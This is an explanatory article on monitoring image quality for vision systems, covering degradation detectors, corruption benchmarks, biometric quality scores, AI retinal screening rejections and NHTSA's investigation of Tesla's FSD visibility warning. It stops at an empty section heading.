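Suppose a camera takes 1,000 images, 100 of them in fog. The network is wrong on 30% of the foggy images and 10% of the clear ones, so it makes 30 errors in fog and 90 in clear weather. A monitor that flags exactly the 100 foggy images has an AUROC of 1 for detecting fog. But it catches only 30 of the 120 errors, and 70 of its 100 alarms are for images the network got right, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.59.

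### Detecting degradation from a detector's own features

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a monitor that detects degradation. They attached a small extra network to an object detector. It takes the detector's internal features from several layers and turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that should describe the damage to the image and not its content. The training is contrastive, which means that it pulls some embeddings together and pushes others apart:

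1. The researchers choose a random chain of degradations, such as blur followed by noise and compression, and apply it to two different photographs.
2. Training makes the embeddings of these two photographs similar and moves them away from those of photographs with other chains. The two photographs show different scenes, so only the damage can make them alike.
3. The researchers also cut out the middle of each damaged photograph and enlarge it to full size, which loses some detail. Training pushes this copy away from the uncropped version, so that the network learns to register small differences.
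4. They average the embeddings of clean training photographs to get a clean prototype.

The score of a new image is its distance from the prototype:

$$S = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

Here $z$ is the image's embedding and $\mu$ is the prototype, both scaled to length 1. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart. The extra network doesn't change the detector's outputs and adds 0.67 milliseconds per image.

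For the main test, the researchers mixed clean photographs from COCO with copies corrupted at five strengths. The corruptions differed somewhat from those used in training. The table gives the AUROC for telling degraded images from clean ones.

| Score | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the clean prototype | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 0.85 | 0.90 |
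| BRISQUE | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| ARNIQA's features, distance to a clean prototype | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Best detector confidence score | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Best measure of predicted box spread | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| ARNIQA's quality score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Other measures of predicted box spread started as low as 0.46. Confidence and box spread both depend on the boxes that the detector reports, and a badly degraded image may produce none. The two ARNIQA rows use the same features, so those features contained information about the damage. The final step, which fits the features to human ratings, apparently discarded much of it.

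The new monitor's success depended on the kind of corruption. It detected even the mildest Gaussian noise almost perfectly. For darkened images, its AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 at the first four strengths, then jumped to 0.98 at the fifth. The monitor was also a poor gauge of severity. The average distance from the prototype rose at every step in strength for only 5 of 19 kinds of corruption, and for Gaussian noise it mostly fell.

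On real driving images in heavy snow, heavy rain or dense fog, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97. Adding simulated weather to the training raised it in every case, including from 0.65 to 0.89 for heavy rain in BDD100K. The researchers had removed images with only weak signs of rain, such as a wet road, so ordinary traffic would be harder. On light snow, the monitor without weather training had an AUROC of 0.51.

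A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the most severely corrupted images, the monitor had to flag 9% of the clean ones. For the mildest corruption, it had to flag 57% of the clean ones.

These figures compare clean images with degraded ones, not right outputs with wrong ones. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may read a degraded image correctly or fail on a clean one. They also tested whether the degradations that are easiest for the monitor to detect do the most harm. Across 24 kinds of degradation at five strengths each, the monitor's AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the percentage drop in the detector's mAP. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because the AUROC cannot rise above 1 while the losses keep growing. Stronger damage tends to raise both numbers, which probably explains some of the rank correlation. Each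 of the 120 data points describes a whole collection of images, so the result is not evidence that the monitor can pick out the individual images that the detector misreads.

### Whether degradation harms a particular network

Corruption benchmarks measure how much accuracy a network loses when researchers damage its test images. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It contains copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs damaged by 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. The original labels still apply, so anyone can compare a network's accuracy on the clean and damaged versions.

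*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) summarizes Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding that high accuracy on clean photographs did not protect networks from the corruptions. According to Wang and colleagues, Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that better network designs alone made little difference, while larger models and some changes to training and preprocessing helped.

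Much larger models are also sensitive to common image changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of change, including JPEG compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust to these changes, which shifted their embeddings and lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used those embeddings.

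*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that the weaknesses of vision-language models differ between model families and do not simply follow the number of parameters. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* cites earlier work reporting that moderate image degradation can improve a model's accuracy. In such cases, an image-quality alarm would go off when the model was more accurate.

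*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measures these effects in satellite images of ships. If detectors tolerate raw images, satellites could detect ships on board without waiting for ground computers to clean up the images. The researchers used 47 scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships to simulate sensors with coarser pixels, more blur and more noise, then trained three small detectors at each quality level. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

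| Ground covered by a pixel | Damage | NanoDet | YOLOv5s | YOLOX-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | standard blur and noise | 0.271 | 0.383 | 0.336 |
| 1 metre | moderate extra noise | 0.284 | 0.372 | 0.348 |
| 1 metre | strongest blur | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.296 |
| 1 metre | strongest noise | 0.239 | 0.331 | 0.315 |
| 1 metre | strongest blur and noise | 0.201 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
| 2 metres | standard blur and noise | 0.246 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
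| 2 metres | strongest blur | 0.229 | 0.256 | 0.286 |
| 2 metres | strongest noise | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| 2 metres | strongest blur and noise | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.168 |

With one-metre pixels, cutting the signal-to-noise ratio to a fifth of its standard value hardly changed the detectors' scores, and two of the three scored slightly higher. Coarser pixels lowered scores most consistently, while the effects of blur and noise depended more on the detector. With two-metre pixels, the strongest blur lowered the score of YOLOv5s by 0.064 but that of YOLOX-S by only 0.015. In five of the six combinations of detector and pixel size, blur and noise together lowered the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A monitor with one limit for blur and another for noise could therefore pass an image that is within both limits but hard for the detector to interpret.

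The researchers trained each detector only once per quality level, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The experiment also differs from the conditions a runtime monitor faces, because each detector had learned from images as poor as those in its test. The losses therefore reflect how much information the damage removed. A detector trained on clean images would probably lose more.

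### Whether the harm falls on this image

Even when fog clearly harms a network, the effect varies between images, so a score that measures only the fog can't identify the ones the network misreads.

Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, computed quality scores for the corrupted images in ImageNet-C and fitted a simple model that predicts from each score whether a classifier labels the image correctly. The table gives the AUROC on images not used to fit the model. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.

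| Score | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-34 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ARNIQA | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| BRISQUE | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| CLIP, matched with the class names | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Top softmax score of a different classifier | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

None of the four ordinary image-quality scores predicted errors much better than guessing, although the test included very severely damaged images. The confidence of a second classifier predicted them far better, even though it was a different network from the one making the errors. Images that are hard for one classifier evidently tend to be hard for others too.

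Drenkow and Unberath explain the gap by the image features each score responds to. A quality score can predict a classifier's errors only if both depend on the same features. They support this with experiments and with a proof that quality and correctness are independent once the image is fixed. The experiments are the stronger evidence, because the proof would hold for any two fixed calculations on one image and so does not rule out a correlation across many images.

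The fifth row is the paper's own method, which uses CLIP to compare the image with the names of the 1,000 classes and takes the strength of the best match as the quality score. The score therefore depends on the task, but no new classifier has to be trained. Over the 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, the average score had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 with the classifiers' average accuracy, but for single images its AUROC was below 0.70. Averages can therefore mislead about how well a score predicts errors on individual images.

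*Data Quality Matters* (2025) reports correlations between image quality and performance of up to 0.74 for object detection and up to 0.87 for segmentation. The best measure was LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to compare a damaged image with its clean original. A camera in use has no clean original to compare against, so it can't run LPIPS. Entropy, which needs only the damaged image, had the weakest correlation.

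*Image Quality and the Reliability of Fabric-Density Measurement* (2026) tests whether image-quality scores predict errors in counting fabric threads from smartphone photographs taken through a magnifier. If a score were useful, error would fall as quality rose, giving a negative correlation. The rank correlation with error was −0.02 for BRISQUE and −0.12 for NIQE. Three scores from deep networks did no better, and for one of them error tended to rise with quality (+0.25). The human reference counts varied between repeated photographs, which could hide a weak correlation but probably not a strong one.

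### Lowering the threshold on poor images

An operator who can't tell which outputs are wrong can still make the whole system more cautious when image quality drops. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, tried this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with pedestrian detectors for automatic emergency braking. They assume that missing a person is worse than braking when no one is there. Another sensor can check a reported pedestrian, but nothing prompts a check for one the detector missed.

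Their monitor computes 12 simple measures of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A normalizing flow, a network that learns how common different combinations of values are, then gives the image a log-likelihood *L*. A low *L* means that such a combination was rare in the training images. The detector's confidence threshold follows from it:

$$\text{threshold} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\bigl(0.15\,(L-33)\bigr)$$

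The researchers cap the result at 0.7. An image with an *L* of 36 gets 0.7, one at 33 gets 0.50, one at 28 gets 0.18 and one at 23 gets 0.05. A pedestrian box with a score of 0.3 would therefore appear in the output at an *L* of 28 but not at 33.

With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the YOLO detector missed many people in low-quality images, but nearly all its detections in those images were real people. That left room to lower the threshold. The table gives averages per image on BDD100K.

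| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, adjusted | Detection precision, fixed threshold | Detection precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

For YOLO, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25, which is a good trade if a missed person is much worse than a false alarm. The adjusted detector still missed more than half of the people in an average image, because a lower threshold can only recover people for whom the detector has produced at least a weak candidate box.

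It is unclear how much of the gain came from measuring quality. The value of 33 is roughly the median of *L* in the training images, so about half of ordinary images get a threshold of 0.5 or less. A fixed threshold below 0.7 would also have found more people, but Kees and colleagues did not compare against one. In the DOBI experiments, using the same lower threshold for every image gave about two thirds of the improvement in F1.

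The evidence that the monitor detects camera faults is also thin. The researchers simulated darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter on only five photographs. *L* changed with all six faults, but at very different rates. It also measures how unusual an image is rather than how poor its quality is, so images from a driving simulator scored clearly lower than real ones although they had no fault. Kees and colleagues expect the system to report a pedestrian all the time if the image is completely corrupted, which would keep the car from ever setting off.

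An alternative is to stop relying on the vision system when image quality is too low. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) describes an image quality safety model for farm machines, developed at the Technical University of Munich. The model estimates whether the perception system can work safely with the current image and reports the image as unsafe if the estimate falls below a minimum. On 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or overexposed, it separated safe from unsafe images with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy. A machine that stops for every unsafe image avoids errors caused by a dirty lens. But the model classifies whole images rather than individual detections, so its accuracy doesn't measure how many obstacles the detector misses in images that pass.

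### Faults in a small part of the image

Kees and colleagues point out that image quality around a pedestrian may matter more than quality over the whole image. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills only 0.4% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame, so a raindrop that hides the pedestrian barely changes the image's average quality. The same raindrop elsewhere in the frame would change the average just as little and might do no harm.

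Wang and colleagues built a large collection of damaged images, including some with heavier damage on the main objects and some with heavier damage on the background. Performance fell quickly as damage to the objects increased, but slowly as damage to the background did. The table shows the rank correlation between several quality measures and object detection performance for each pattern of damage.

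| Measure | Even damage | Mostly on objects | Mostly on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (needs the original) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| MANIQA, human-trained | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| RA-MIQA, machine-trained | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

All three did best when the damage was even, as it is in most corruption benchmarks. Those benchmarks may therefore overstate how well they work on uneven damage from mud, raindrops or glare. A single summary of the whole image can also be too coarse to reflect damage to an object's outline or texture, according to Ding and colleagues.

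Scoring the image tile by tile, as soiling detectors do, helps only if the monitor can identify which tiles matter. Kees and colleagues plan to measure quality within the object detector's boxes. This could show that a detected pedestrian is blurred, but it would miss one so blurred that the detector drew no box.

### Errors on clean images

Many errors have nothing to do with image quality. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran the large version of the YOLOv8 detector on 2,693 ordinary COCO photographs of people, and it found 64.3% of the people at a confidence threshold of 0.5. An earlier analysis they cite found that the main causes of detector failures were small size and partial occlusion, which are both common in sharp, well-exposed pictures. On a separate set of photographs taken in rain, snow and fog, the detector found 66.1% of the people.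 The two sets show different scenes, so the comparison doesn't show that bad weather is harmless, but a monitor that accepted the ordinary photographs and rejected the others would not have reduced the share of people missed.

Measuring how unusual the detector's internal features were did not help either. Three such methods had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54 for identifying the ordinary photographs in which the detector missed a person. The photographs resembled the training images, so little about them was unusual.

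Zimmermann and colleagues got much better results by training a monitor on the detector's failures. They labelled each training photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it and safe otherwise. The monitor combines the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and is trained to make the two match on safe photographs and differ on unsafe ones. Its AUROC was 0.929. With the alarm threshold set to reject 5% of safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted.

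Most of this gain seems to come from the failure labels and the combined features. A version that replaced the agreement measure with an ordinary classifier reached 83.7%, while a classifier trained on the same labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. The monitor has to run DINO on every image, which adds significant computation.

The monitor helped less when conditions changed. At the same alarm threshold, the share of people the detector found in bad-weather photographs that the monitor accepted rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The average share across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and the weather photographs, rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in accepted images.

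## Image-quality checks in use: fingerprints and faces, eye screening, driving

Zimmermann and colleagues got good results from a monitor trained on a detector's own failures. Fingerprint researchers had taken a similar approach two decades earlier. In 2004 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a quality score trained on the results of fingerprint matching, and most later work on biometric quality uses the same idea.

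### Quality as a forecast of recognition

A fingerprint or face recognition system compares a new image with a stored one and computes a match score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the two images as showing the same person. It can wrongly accept images of two different people (a false match) or wrongly reject two images of the same person (a false non-match). Poor images mainly cause false non-matches, because they hide the features that the two images should share.

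*Performance of Biometric Sample Quality Measures* (Grother and Tabassi, 2006) distinguishes three meanings of quality. Utility is the usefulness described earlier, here for recognition. Fidelity here is how closely the image matches the finger, face or eye itself, not a clean original image. Character is a property of the finger, face or eye, such as scarring or an eyelid that droops over the iris. A perfectly sharp image of a badly scarred finger has high fidelity but may have low utility.

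Utility is the meaning of quality that matters for a warning, and it can be tested. In *Performance of Biometric Quality Measures* (2007), Grother and Tabassi treat the quality algorithm as a black box that turns an image into a number, and judge it only by how well that number predicts matching results. They also describe how to label training images with quality values taken from match scores, so that nobody has to rate the images by eye.

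The 2004 fingerprint score, NFIQ, used labels of this kind. For each fingerprint, the developers compared the score against another print of the same finger with the scores against prints of other fingers:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $s$ is the match score for the same finger, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for other fingers. If a print scores 70 against another print of the same finger, and its scores against prints of other fingers average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, the normalized score is 5. The developers sorted these values into five bins and trained a small neural network to predict the bin from a single image, so it needs no second print at runtime. Tabassi and Grother report in *Biometric Quality* that prints in the best bin cause fewer recognition errors than prints in the worst.

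NFIQ 2, released in 2016, replaced the five levels with a scale from 0 to 100. Its developers trained it to distinguish prints that match very well from prints that match very badly, and the score reflects the estimated probability that a print belongs to the first group. ISO/IEC 29794, the international standard for biometric sample quality, also treats a quality score as a prediction of utility, and has separate parts for fingerprints and faces.

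A quality score computed from one image still depends on an assumption about the other image in the comparison. Henniger, Fu and Kurz point out in *Utility-based performance evaluation of biometric sample quality measures* that utility depends on the stored references. For example, a photograph of a face turned to one side might match another side view but fail against a passport photograph. They list three uses for a quality score: deciding whether to take another image, choosing the best of a series, and weighting the results when a system combines several biometrics.

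### The error-versus-discard test

Grother and Tabassi's 2007 paper also proposed what has become the standard test of a quality score. They called it error versus reject, and the newer name is error versus discard, because "reject" has other meanings in biometrics. It works as follows:

1. Testers collect pairs of images known to show the same person and compute a match score for each pair.
2. They set the matching threshold so that a chosen share of the pairs fails, such as 1% or 2%. The threshold then stays fixed.
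3. The quality algorithm scores each new image without access to the match results.
4. The testers discard the pairs whose new images have the lowest quality and recalculate the false non-match rate among the rest.
5. They repeat this for larger discarded shares and plot the error rate against the share discarded.

The result resembles a risk-coverage curve with its horizontal axis reversed, except that the ranking comes from image quality instead of the recognition system's confidence, and only false non-matches count as errors.

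Ngan (2021) illustrates the test with eight pairs, three of which fail to match. The table shows the example as the test discards pairs one by one, starting with the lowest quality. The last column is for a perfect quality score, which would discard the three failures first.

| Pairs discarded | Quality of the last one | Its match score | Error rate of the rest | Error rate, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
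| 0 | – | – | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 27 | 0.57 (failed) | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 29 | 0.90 (matched) | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 32 | 0.72 (failed) | 20.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 57 | 0.81 (matched) | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 68 | 0.85 (matched) | 33.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 74 | 0.60 (failed) | 0% | 0% |

The error rate rises whenever the test discards a pair that would have matched. A quality score unrelated to whether pairs match would leave the error rate at about 37.5% on average, however many pairs were discarded. This score does better, but one pair that failed to match has a quality of 74, near the top, and one that matched has a quality of 29, near the bottom.

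NIST runs a continuing test of this kind for faces, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. According to Daon, which sells face-quality software, NIST uses 15 of the most accurate face verification algorithms and sets their thresholds so that 1% of genuine comparisons fail. It then removes the images with the lowest quality scores. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports that, in the August 2025 results, removing the 5% of images the company's algorithm scored lowest cut the false non-match rate to 0.30%, the best of 56 algorithms in one of two test scenarios. That scenario compared photographs taken on entry to the country with visa photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Daon Pixel in image quality pole positions*.

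Cutting errors by 70% is a large gain, but most of the discarded images were probably usable. Of 10,000 comparisons, each with its own new image, 100 would fail without the quality test. After the test discards 500 images, the remaining 9,500 have an error rate of 0.30%, or about 29 failures. The discarded images therefore include about 71 that would have failed and 429 that would have matched. About six out of seven discards were unnecessary, even with the leading algorithm in that scenario. This is acceptable at an airport gate if a second photograph takes a few seconds.

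The test also makes discarding look more effective than it is in practice, because it leaves discarded images out of the calculation. At a border, the traveller still has to be identified. Another photograph will probably solve the problem if the first was blurred because the traveller moved, but if a fingerprint is poor because the finger is scarred, the next print will be poor too, and the operator needs another finger or a manual check. Because the test counts only false non-matches, a good result is not evidence that the system lets in fewer impostors.

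A traveller also can't tell from a single number what to change, so NIST has a second evaluation for software that detects particular defects. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) covers this evaluation and uses passport photographs to show why it is useful. An applicant can act on a message about closed eyes or uneven lighting, but not on a score of 43. Since October 2023, NIST has evaluated overall quality scores through the same programme, so developers submit one piece of software for both.

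Some newer methods don't need match scores for training. Ozgur (2026) measures how much a vision transformer's description of each image patch changes from one layer to the next. On 5.5 million face images sorted into 11 quality groups, the changes became steadily smaller as quality rose. Like any other method, this one still has to be judged on error-versus-discard curves.

### Retinal photographs that a system refuses to grade

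Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices any change, and can cause blindness. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a doctor reading the photographs. The system refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another screening in 12 months, or reports that the image quality is insufficient.

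Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the authorization in 2018. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed people with diabetes, and the software checked image quality while the patient was still at the camera. If repeated attempts failed, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops, as they did for about a quarter of participants. The system gave a result for 819 of the 852 people for whom a specialist reading centre had established a diagnosis, and gave no result for the other 33 (3.9%).

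The trial's sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 91% apply only to the 819 people who received a result. People whose photographs are rejected are unlikely to be a random sample, because cataracts and small pupils spoil retinal photographs and become more common with age. Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing from it, provided the person then sees a specialist.

This condition was hard to meet in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed a similar system in 11 clinics and published their findings in 2020. The system rejected 393 (21%) of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Only two clinics had a dedicated screening room that nurses could darken. In the others, the light made pupils shrink and the photographs came out too dark. The developers had set a strict quality limit to avoid wrong results, so the system rejected images with some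 blur or a dark area even when it could have made a confident prediction from them.

Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to visit a specialist at another site on another day. That was a serious hardship for people who had no car or would lose a day's pay, and some of them had nothing wrong with their eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected an unnecessary referral. The nurses also lost time retaking photographs that they considered good enough. Before the system arrived, they had sent photographs to a specialist and sometimes waited up to ten weeks for an answer. The system's immediate answers are a clear improvement for patients whose photographs it accepts, but the others could have to travel to a specialist instead of waiting for one to review their photographs.

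Google's team responded by changing the procedure so that specialists would review ungradable photographs together with the patient's records, and a rejection would no longer lead automatically to a referral. This is often the easiest remedy, since a person can sometimes read a photograph that the software rejects, but it gives up some of the specialists' time that the software saves.

In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on a later, larger Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where the system's overall accuracy was 94.7%. Of these patients, 31.5% were referred for sight-threatening disease, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight, so that figure is only an upper limit on the share referred because of a bad photograph. It suggests that a clinic should plan for all referrals, not only those that the algorithm makes on medical grounds.

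The 3.9% rejection rate in the American trial is a share of people, measured after repeated attempts and eye drops, while the 21% in the Thai clinics is a share of images, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, the gap means a developer can't expect a trial's rejection rate to hold in a clinic with different rooms, staff and procedures.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warning

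Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla while the driver supervises. It perceives the road using only cameras. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced what the US road-safety regulator calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

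The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It had identified four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. At this stage, NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

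On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this first stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and opened a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, in a second summary with the same title. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA has also narrowed its description of the problem to the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

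The agency's case is still open, and its findings are preliminary. In the crashes it has reviewed, NHTSA says, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. In Tesla's responses, the agency also found further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

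NHTSA's summaries don't include how many seconds the drivers had, but stopping distance gives an estimate of how many they would need. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 97 metres before stopping. At full speed the car covers that distance in 3.5 seconds, so an alert about a stationary obstacle has to come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it, and earlier if the driver was relying on the system and looking elsewhere. A monitor that detected every foggy scene, but only one second before impact, would prevent few crashes despite its excellent detection rate.

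The missed vehicles also point to a weakness that a camera-based monitor may share with the system it checks. Fog that hides the car ahead removes information the detector needs, and the monitor has to detect this loss from the same images. The checks for blocked lenses described earlier don't solve this problem, because glare, fog and dust can degrade images even when the lens is clean.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is weak evidence that the update helps, because affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and Tesla identified no possible effect in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles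 had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated monitors, and is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

These nine cases can't establish how often the monitor fails, because all of them are crashes and they leave out every occasion on which an alert came in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

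Much of what is missing appears in the 24 questions of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which the agency sent to Tesla on 2 July. Several ask for the figures that anyone would need to judge a monitor:

- **Timing.** How long does the system take to recognize poor visibility after it comes into view? How long is it from there to the alert, and from the alert to the moment FSD disengages?
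- **Threshold.** What confidence value triggers each alert?
- **Errors.** How many true and false alarms, and how many correct and incorrect silences, did Tesla count for two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker"?
- **Range.** How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare?
- **Exposure.** How many miles have Teslas driven each month with FSD and in other modes?

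The agency also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed detections. Making a monitor less sensitive reduces the false alarms that annoy drivers, but it also increases the number of problems the monitor misses.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognize that they had to intervene. Even a correct and early detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert. According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

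NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears particularly relevant to the design of the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not in the public file, and its title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla's position is only partly public. Tesla says on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a new technique, direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The July letter also quotes 15 public claims, most of them social media posts, and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD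 struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Both claims are hard to reconcile with a monitor meant to detect when the system can't see.

Tesla has given the agency much more than this, but some of it is confidential. For example, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire response, so no public version exists.

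Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. These include the answers on the individual crashes, the alerts and their thresholds, photon counting, changes to reduce false detections, and the radar document. The memo did not extend the deadline for the error counts or the question about the yellow alert. NHTSA's documents published up to 6 August contain no defect finding or recall request. An engineering analysis may or may not lead to a recall.

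### Who can take another picture

All three systems can reject an image, but the consequences differ widely. At a border gate, a rejection delays the traveller by a few seconds and the traveller can usually correct the cause, so it is reasonable to reject six usable photographs to stop one bad one. In a clinic, a retake takes minutes, and a final rejection can make a patient lose a day. The same ratio would be hard to defend there unless a specialist could look at the rejected photographs first.

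Retakes help only when the cause of the bad image goes away. If one photograph in five fails and the failures are independent, three attempts leave fewer than 1% of people without a usable photograph. But a cataract or a room that is too bright can spoil all three. Eye drops and a darker room work because they change the conditions.

A car takes many new pictures every second, but in fog they are all foggy, and the system can't put off its decision until the image improves. If it refuses to rely on the images, it has to slow down, use a different sensor or give control to the driver. Fog affects radar much less than cameras, but FSD relies on cameras alone, so it can only slow down or hand over to the driver, who needs several seconds to take over. A late refusal is a nuisance for a traveller or a patient, but for a driver it may be no better than no warning.

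False refusals are harmful in a car too. Sudden braking for harmless glare can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers learn to ignore an alert that appears every sunny morning. A carmaker's system therefore has to detect poor visibility early and with few false alarms, and there is less opportunity than in a clinic or an airport to correct a missed detection or a false alarm.

### What vehicle and aviation rules require

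The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires the braking system to continuously detect malfunctions, including loss of performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and to show the driver a warning light. The standard does not cover systems such as FSD. In the Tesla case, NHTSA is using its general power to investigate safety defects.

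United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply, go further for cars that drive themselves in a lane. UN Regulation No. 157 requires such a system to detect environmental conditions that reduce its detection range and to compensate for them, for example by not switching on, slowing down, or handing control back to the driver. After a request to take over, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that the driver must supervise throughout, so it is the closer equivalent for FSD. It requires the manufacturer to document the system's limits and how the system responds to them.

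Aviation has stricter numerical requirements for satellite navigation, but not yet for cameras. For the most demanding satellite-guided approaches in common use, International Civil Aviation Organization standards require an alert within 6 seconds when the position error exceeds a set limit. The chance of missing such an error may be no more than 2 in 10 million per approach. More generally, rules for large aircraft require systems to inform the crew of unsafe operating conditions so that the crew can correct them.

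The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has so far relied mainly on guidance for learned vision systems. In its 2024 paper on machine learning, the agency asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they designed the system, and to indicate confidence in the outputs. The paper sets no figure comparable to the 6 seconds or the 2 in 10 million, so each developer has to propose and justify its own.

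## Turning scores into alarms: thresholds, false alarms and combined monitors

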